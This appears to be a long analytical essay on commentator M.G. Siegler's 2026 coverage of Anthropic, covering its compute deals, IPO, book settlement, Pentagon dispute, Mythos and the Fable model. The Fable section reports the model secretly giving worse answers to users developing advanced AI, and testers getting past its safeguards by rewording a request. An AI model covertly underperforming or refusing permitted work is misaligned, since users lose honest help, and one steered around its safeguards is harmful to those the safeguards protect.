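The shortage could return because either side can end Anthropic's two agreements with SpaceX at 90 days' notice, the first from January 2027 and the second from March. If SpaceX wanted its data centers back for its own models, Anthropic might lose them before their replacements were ready. The agreements will cost about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once all the capacity is available. Cape Fear Advisors compare this with about $45.8 billion that Anthropic expects to spend on longer-term commitments in the year to September 2027.

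Ben Thompson was more worried about prices. In a summary on Stratechery's *Anthropic* page, he called the core business "very profitable" but warned that competition might wipe out all of the profits. The two problems could easily happen at once, since Anthropic would still owe money on its long-term computing contracts if its prices fell.

### Who would go public first?

On the last day of 2025, Siegler (2025) predicted in *10 Big Predictions for 2026* that no major AI company would go public in the United States before 2027. He considered whether Anthropic might hurry to go public to put pressure on OpenAI, but expected it to stay private a bit longer. His prediction was right about OpenAI but wrong about Anthropic.

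He has since given himself rather generous credit for the forecast. In April he described it as a prediction about OpenAI. In September he recalled it when OpenAI and other companies delayed their IPOs, in a post about the prospectus for Anthropic's upcoming IPO.

Siegler admitted that his April arguments supported both sides of whether OpenAI should go public soon. Among his reasons to wait, OpenAI was changing so quickly that nobody could forecast its business a few months ahead, several executives were leaving or on leave, and SpaceX's IPO would absorb some of the demand for AI shares. OpenAI had also just raised $122 billion privately, but he argued that even this would run out before it made a profit. And if Anthropic went public first, investors would have its results to compare with OpenAI's.

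Then, on a single day in May, news broke that OpenAI was preparing a confidential filing for an IPO, SpaceX published its prospectus, and leaked figures suggested that Anthropic was about to make a quarterly profit. In *The Great AI IPO Race*, Siegler did not believe this was a coincidence and wrote that it "feels like jockeying". He offered no proof in the public part of the column, but the leaked forecast was accurate. Anthropic announced its own confidential filing on June 1.

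By June 12 Siegler had come to think that OpenAI might do better to wait to go public. Altman had told employees that there could be good reasons to stay private if AI systems were about to start improving themselves rapidly. Siegler's reasons were more commercial. OpenAI had already missed the advantage of going first and was far behind Anthropic on the path to profitability, so investors might judge it harshly. He mainly doubted whether OpenAI could afford to wait, because it would need to raise money again.

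OpenAI did wait to go public. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that later that month the company was considering a delay to 2027 while Altman held out for a $1 trillion valuation. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up.

In September, Siegler wrote that it made sense for Anthropic to go public while its numbers looked good, because its revenue and costs had been converging during the year but would probably diverge again. The third-quarter results five weeks later supported his prediction, with slower growth and higher costs. He also noted that Anthropic would be the first "pure-play AI bet" on the stock market. SpaceX has rockets and Google has advertising, but Anthropic has no other business to fall back on if AI disappoints.

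Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) confirms that this was the largest IPO on record and the first by a major AI lab. The sale initially raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The banks running the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million shares, bringing the total to the $93.5 billion Siegler reported.

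The separate sale to technology companies took Anthropic's total for the day to just under $120 billion. Siegler noted that this was still less than the $122 billion OpenAI raised in its private round, which he called "wild". The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, which received its money at once, while OpenAI's investors had so far only promised some of theirs.

Stan reported that the shares rose on their first day even though US stock indexes fell to seven-month lows. Siegler suggested that Anthropic might be partly responsible for the fall, because funds were selling other shares to buy it. He offered no figures, and he gave more weight to NVIDIA's troubles and to fears after the US elections about the future of data center construction.

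OpenAI had still not gone public by early December 2026. Brockman said in November that the company expected to be ready in 2027. By then, investors will be able to compare it with Anthropic's published accounts, as Siegler warned in April.

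## Does he believe Anthropic and Dario Amodei on safety?

Siegler mostly believes that Amodei means what he says about the dangers of AI. He is much less sure that Amodei is right, and he thinks Anthropic is bad at politics and at explaining itself. In 2025 he was much more suspicious of the company's motives.

### The book settlement

In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers at least $1.5 billion for downloading pirated copies of their books. Siegler first thought the company was doing the decent thing, probably for $50 million at most. After seeing the real figure, he offered a less flattering explanation in *A Cynical Read on Anthropic's Book Settlement*.

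Anthropic had just raised a great deal of money and could afford such a payment. Siegler suggested that Amodei had "set a floor price on AI training infringement" that OpenAI, the tech giants and maybe Elon Musk's xAI could pay, but smaller rivals could not. He compared this to pulling up a drawbridge, and warned the authors who were celebrating that they might end up with fewer AI companies bidding for their work.

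A simpler explanation for the settlement is the size of the possible damages. The lawsuit covered 482,460 books, and the law allowed damages of up to $150,000 for each, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. The theoretical maximum was about $72 billion, and a trial was due in December. Anthropic settled for roughly $3,000 a book, or 2% of that maximum. Siegler knew the company risked a much larger bill, but he had expected the copyright owners to accept very little, as they often do after demanding enormous sums from technology companies. In a footnote, he suggested another motive, that Anthropic feared what the other side might find in its files before the trial.

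The payment also did less to keep out rivals than he thought. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic to pay $1.5 billion to authors in landmark AI settlement*, explains that the judge had ruled that training on books was fair use but that Anthropic should have bought its copies. By that reasoning, a new company can buy its books and avoid the floor price, which applies only to companies that pirated them.

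### The fight with the Pentagon

Anthropic's contract with the US Department of Defense, worth up to $200 million, barred using Claude for mass surveillance inside the United States or in weapons that pick out and kill targets without human oversight. The department accepted those terms in the summer of 2025, according to a discussion at the Hoover Institution. In January 2026 the department, which the Trump administration had renamed the Department of War, decided that all its AI contracts must allow "any lawful use".

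Anthropic would not agree. On February 24, according to Brookings, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until the end of the week to give in. Hegseth threatened to cancel the contract, label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or compel its cooperation under the Defense Production Act. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic publicly refused the day before the deadline. The government then applied the supply chain label, which is meant for foreign adversaries and had never been given to an American company, according to *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War* (Rinehart, 2026).

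Platformer pointed out that no statute covers autonomous weapons and no regulation sets standards for surveillance using AI, so the word "lawful" in the new terms would have ruled out almost nothing. Amodei had described both dangers in January in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), an essay on the risks of powerful AI. He wrote that today's dictators are limited by their need for people to carry out their orders, because people sometimes refuse, and that AI would remove this limit.

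Siegler thought the dispute had less to do with principle, and in *AI Am Become Death* he called it "a fairly straightforward culture clash" between an administration and a company that disliked each other. His main evidence was that the Pentagon signed a deal with OpenAI almost at once. OpenAI soon amended the contract after a public backlash, and kept it. This supports his view, since the department was apparently willing to bargain with a company it found easier to deal with, but the disagreement over surveillance and weapons was still real. Rinehart also describes a cultural divide, but thinks the two sides were arguing about something important, which was whether the state or a supplier decides how the military uses AI.

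Siegler was harsher about Amodei himself in *When Knees Buckle, then Bend, then Break*. Amodei had been sending defiant messages on Slack, and a few days later he gave an interview to Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of *The Economist*. Siegler found it painful to watch and compared Amodei to Theon Greyjoy, the arrogant young lord in *Game of Thrones* whom a torturer breaks and renames Reek. "Amodei had no choice. His mistake was in thinking that he did," Siegler wrote. The rest of the column is for paying subscribers.

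"No choice" is too strong, because Amodei could have accepted the contract. Anthropic took the penalty instead. He seems to have changed his tone more than his position. He also had more bargaining power than the comparison with Reek suggests, because the American operation against Iran depended heavily on Anthropic's technology, and by late April the White House was looking for ways to bring the company back. Rinehart considers the Pentagon's concern legitimate but faults how it acted. It had allowed 180 days to renegotiate its AI contracts but labeled Anthropic a risk after 53.

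### Mythos and the nuclear comparison

In the Pentagon column, Siegler also asked people to stop comparing AI to nuclear weapons. Amodei had said that selling NVIDIA's chips to China was like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Siegler objected that nuclear weapons exist only to destroy or, at best, to deter, while even people who fear AI accept that it has good uses. He added that anyone who took the comparison seriously should want the government to take over building AI, which he thought no serious person wanted.

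This is a fair complaint about the rhetoric but a weak reply to the worry behind it. Amodei has written an essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, about the good AI could do. His comparison is about how much harm a technology could cause in the wrong hands, which its good uses don't reduce.

A month later, Siegler found the comparison harder to resist. Anthropic had announced Mythos and, through Project Glasswing, was giving a few trusted organizations access so they could fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. In *The Casual Catastrophe of AI*, Siegler admitted that it "does feel a bit Manhattan Project-y".

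He believed Anthropic about this danger because, from what security experts said, Mythos was mostly finding flaws that a capable person could have found with enough time. Nobody had found them because nobody wants to spend years searching old software for bugs that may not exist. An AI model can do it quickly and everywhere, and some of the flaws Mythos found were decades old. Attackers would eventually get similar tools, and Siegler didn't think deterrence would work, since many of them are individuals or tiny groups who are hard to identify in advance.

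Om Malik, a technology writer and investor, saw the same announcement as a performance. In *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man*, Malik (2026) noted that a *mythos* in ancient Greek was a story people accepted without checking. He argued that Anthropic admits to frightening things so that it looks honest and nobody asks for proof, and he called the confession "inoculation against scrutiny". One of his readers suggested a more ordinary reason for the name, that Mythos is the next size up from Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

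Malik was right that outsiders could not test a model they could not use. But the owner of a piece of software can check whether a reported flaw exists. Siegler therefore had better grounds for believing Anthropic about Mythos than he would have for believing its warnings about the more distant future.

### Fable's hidden limits

Anthropic lost some of this goodwill in June 2026, when it released Fable. The company had designed the model to give worse answers to people using it to develop their own advanced AI systems, without notifying them. The programmer Simon Willison objected in a post titled *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026).

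Anthropic explained the restriction in Fable's system card, the technical report that accompanied the release, which Stratechery quotes at length. Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". The restriction would work by rewriting a user's request, adjusting the model's internal workings as it ran, or giving it a little extra training. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

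After the protests, Anthropic changed the policy so that Fable would pass such requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, and notify the user. Siegler asked who had thought the original plan would work for a company "trying to grab the ethical high ground" and help with the public's distrust of AI.

Siegler (2026) expanded on this a day later in *Anthropic's Heel Turn*, calling it "insanity to handle this via subterfuge" because academics who study AI and researchers who measure models might have legitimate reasons to make the requests Anthropic was blocking. He thought the company was bad at judging how others would react, rather than "nefarious", and that its people assumed good intentions would excuse whatever they did. Their idealism had helped keep staff loyal when Meta's Mark Zuckerberg offered them fortunes to leave, but Siegler thought it was becoming a liability. He compared Anthropic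 to Anakin Skywalker, the *Star Wars* hero who turns to evil to save his wife.

Siegler wrongly thought the hidden limits were there to stop distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The system card lists distillation among the problems that Anthropic handled openly. The hidden limits were for other work, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models. His criticism still holds and is perhaps stronger as a result, because copying Claude's answers takes something from Anthropic, while a chip designer who asks for help is using the product more or less as intended. The small percentage affected was also little comfort, because customers couldn't tell whether they were part of it.

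### The White House shuts Fable down

On June 12, the same week, the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable and Mythos. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone. Officials believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and several news reports named Amazon, Anthropic's largest outside shareholder, as the source of the warning.

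Siegler thought Anthropic was probably right about the technical question. So did the security expert Katie Moussouris, in an interview with *The Atlantic* excerpted by Willison (2026). Fable refused when the testers asked it to review deliberately insecure code for security issues, but it complied when they asked it to "fix this code". Moussouris considered that normal behavior for a model meant to help defenders.

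Even so, *Regulation for Thee, Not for Me*, by Siegler (2026), blames Anthropic for much of the trouble because the company spent years demanding stricter controls on AI and then objected when it got one. Siegler was also unimpressed that Amodei had reportedly kept the White House waiting for an hour and fifteen minutes, writing that wherever Amodei was, "This is a CEO situation." Someone in the administration had told reporters that he was at a wellness retreat, which Anthropic flatly denied.

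The charge of hypocrisy in the column's title is not very convincing. A company can want laws that apply to all AI developers and still object to a sudden order against its own product, especially one that, according to Anthropic, gave no details of the security concern. Siegler's better point was the practical one that Anthropic has to work with governments it dislikes. It had already compromised once, by taking money from Middle Eastern investors after first opposing the idea.

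He briefly wondered whether Anthropic had wanted this all along, as a way to force the government to start regulating AI. But he noted that the administration showed no interest in regulating anyone else.

### What if Anthropic is right?

By August Siegler thought the criticism had gone too far. Some of it came with success, because people are harder on a leader than on an underdog. It has continued since then, and *Inside the cult of Anthropic* (D'Ancona, 2026), a hostile profile, appeared the week after the company's stock market listing. In his August column, Siegler defended Anthropic against one particular accusation, that it preaches caution only to protect its business.

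1. Critics assume that Anthropic's positions are self-serving. When it sounds unenthusiastic about open models, which anyone can download and run, they hear a company guarding its lead. When Amodei signs a call for a controlled slowdown of AI development, they see a drawbridge going up.
2. All companies act in their own interest, but Anthropic is "more ideologically driven than most" and largely believes what it says.
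3. AI systems may be close to recursive self-improvement, meaning that they do the research that produces better AI systems. Progress might then become too fast for people to understand or stop.
4. If that is so, Anthropic could be right to push for a slowdown, whatever it gains from one.

Most of the column is about the third step. Siegler considers the objection that people could turn off the data centers, and asks whether that might mean turning off the internet and crippling much of the world's infrastructure. He adds that a chip shortage could slow things down, but a self-improving system might learn to run on existing chips. He thinks recent security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic were due mostly to human carelessness, though they also reminded him of the raptors testing the fences in *Jurassic Park*. He also recalls earlier false alarms, such as Google engineer Blake Lemoine's claim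 that a chatbot was conscious, and wonders if such people were early rather than wrong.

Siegler doesn't endorse the conclusion. Anthropic's rhetoric often annoys him. He admits that much of the subject is probably beyond him, though he isn't sure anyone fully understands it.

He is right that a claim can be true even if the person making it stands to profit. A tobacco company would profit from saying that a rival's cigarettes cause cancer, and it would be correct. But motives still matter when people have to take a claim on trust, and the column offers a series of possibilities with almost no evidence that self-improvement is near. Some of the best-known claims come from Anthropic itself. In a passage that Lockwood quotes, Amodei's January essay said AI might be "only 1–2 years away" from building its own successor, and Fable's system card said that recent models could speed up their own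 development. In June Siegler had been more skeptical, calling the labs' new interest in self-improvement a "seemingly coordinated pivot" to a new talking point.

Caution could be reasonable even without strong evidence, because a small chance of an irreversible disaster might justify a precaution with serious drawbacks. But that argument requires some estimate of how likely the disaster is, how serious the drawbacks of slowing down are, and whether China would slow down too. Siegler raises the question about China only in passing.

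In *Anthropic Against Itself*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht agrees that people who sincerely fear AI have no need to exaggerate. But he argues that listeners discount Anthropic's warnings because the company wants to be a neutral source of them while also campaigning for disputed policies.

Siegler also leaves out the awkward question of why Anthropic is still building these systems if it is right about the risks. The computer scientist Cal Newport was appalled by what its employees said in public. As he understood them, they believed they were making a weapon of mass destruction, probably could not prevent an accident with it, and had no plans to stop.

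### Critics who think Anthropic is sincere

Ben Thompson of Stratechery agrees with Siegler that Anthropic believes what it says, and finds that alarming. In June he went through several of its decisions and found a business reason for each, though the company could cite safety every time. Anthropic would gain from dealing directly with users, because other companies' software could otherwise make its models interchangeable. It would also gain from having customers' data. With Fable, it began keeping all usage data for 30 days, even for business customers it had promised that it would keep none. It said it would not train on this data, but Thompson expected that to change. Anthropic would also gain if nobody else could build leading models.

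Thompson argued that people who think only they take the danger seriously will excuse almost anything they do, though he did not accuse Anthropic of faking its concern. Stratechery's *Department of Defense/War* page sums this up as a "license to aggressively favor its business". He was also unimpressed by Amodei's call to slow down, which Stratechery's *Government Organizations* page describes as unrealistic and aimed mostly at political control of AI.

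This is a better criticism than the one Siegler answered in August, because it holds even if Anthropic is sincere. But Thompson overreaches when he concludes that Anthropic's leaders effectively want "power over everything and everyone". His best evidence was the hidden limits on Fable, which Anthropic dropped within days of the first complaints.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, is kinder to Anthropic than Thompson is. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with bold stands and a relatively strong safety culture, but still considers that culture inadequate. He argues that a company can be the best available choice and still not be good enough. He thinks Anthropic might make AI safe if careful people with good procedures can do it, but that the outlook is grim for everyone if the problem is much harder.

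### OpenAI's messages

Siegler gives OpenAI less credit for sincerity. When it took over the Pentagon work, Sam Altman said he was trying to calm things down, and Siegler noted drily that he had done so by taking a contract from his biggest rival. In *AI in a Time of War*, Siegler called the move entirely predictable and reported that Amodei had called Altman's account "mendacious". Altman conceded that the deal had looked "sloppy". In June, Siegler noted that OpenAI stayed quiet while the government shut down Fable, although its own models might have had the same weakness.

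In September, Siegler (2026) wrote in *AI's Mixed Messages • Siri AI's Potential Developer Problem* that the leading AI companies contradict themselves in almost every headline. He says they promise a bright future and warn of catastrophe, then offer the technology they are building as the solution. The free opening of the post doesn't exempt Anthropic from this complaint or distinguish it from OpenAI.
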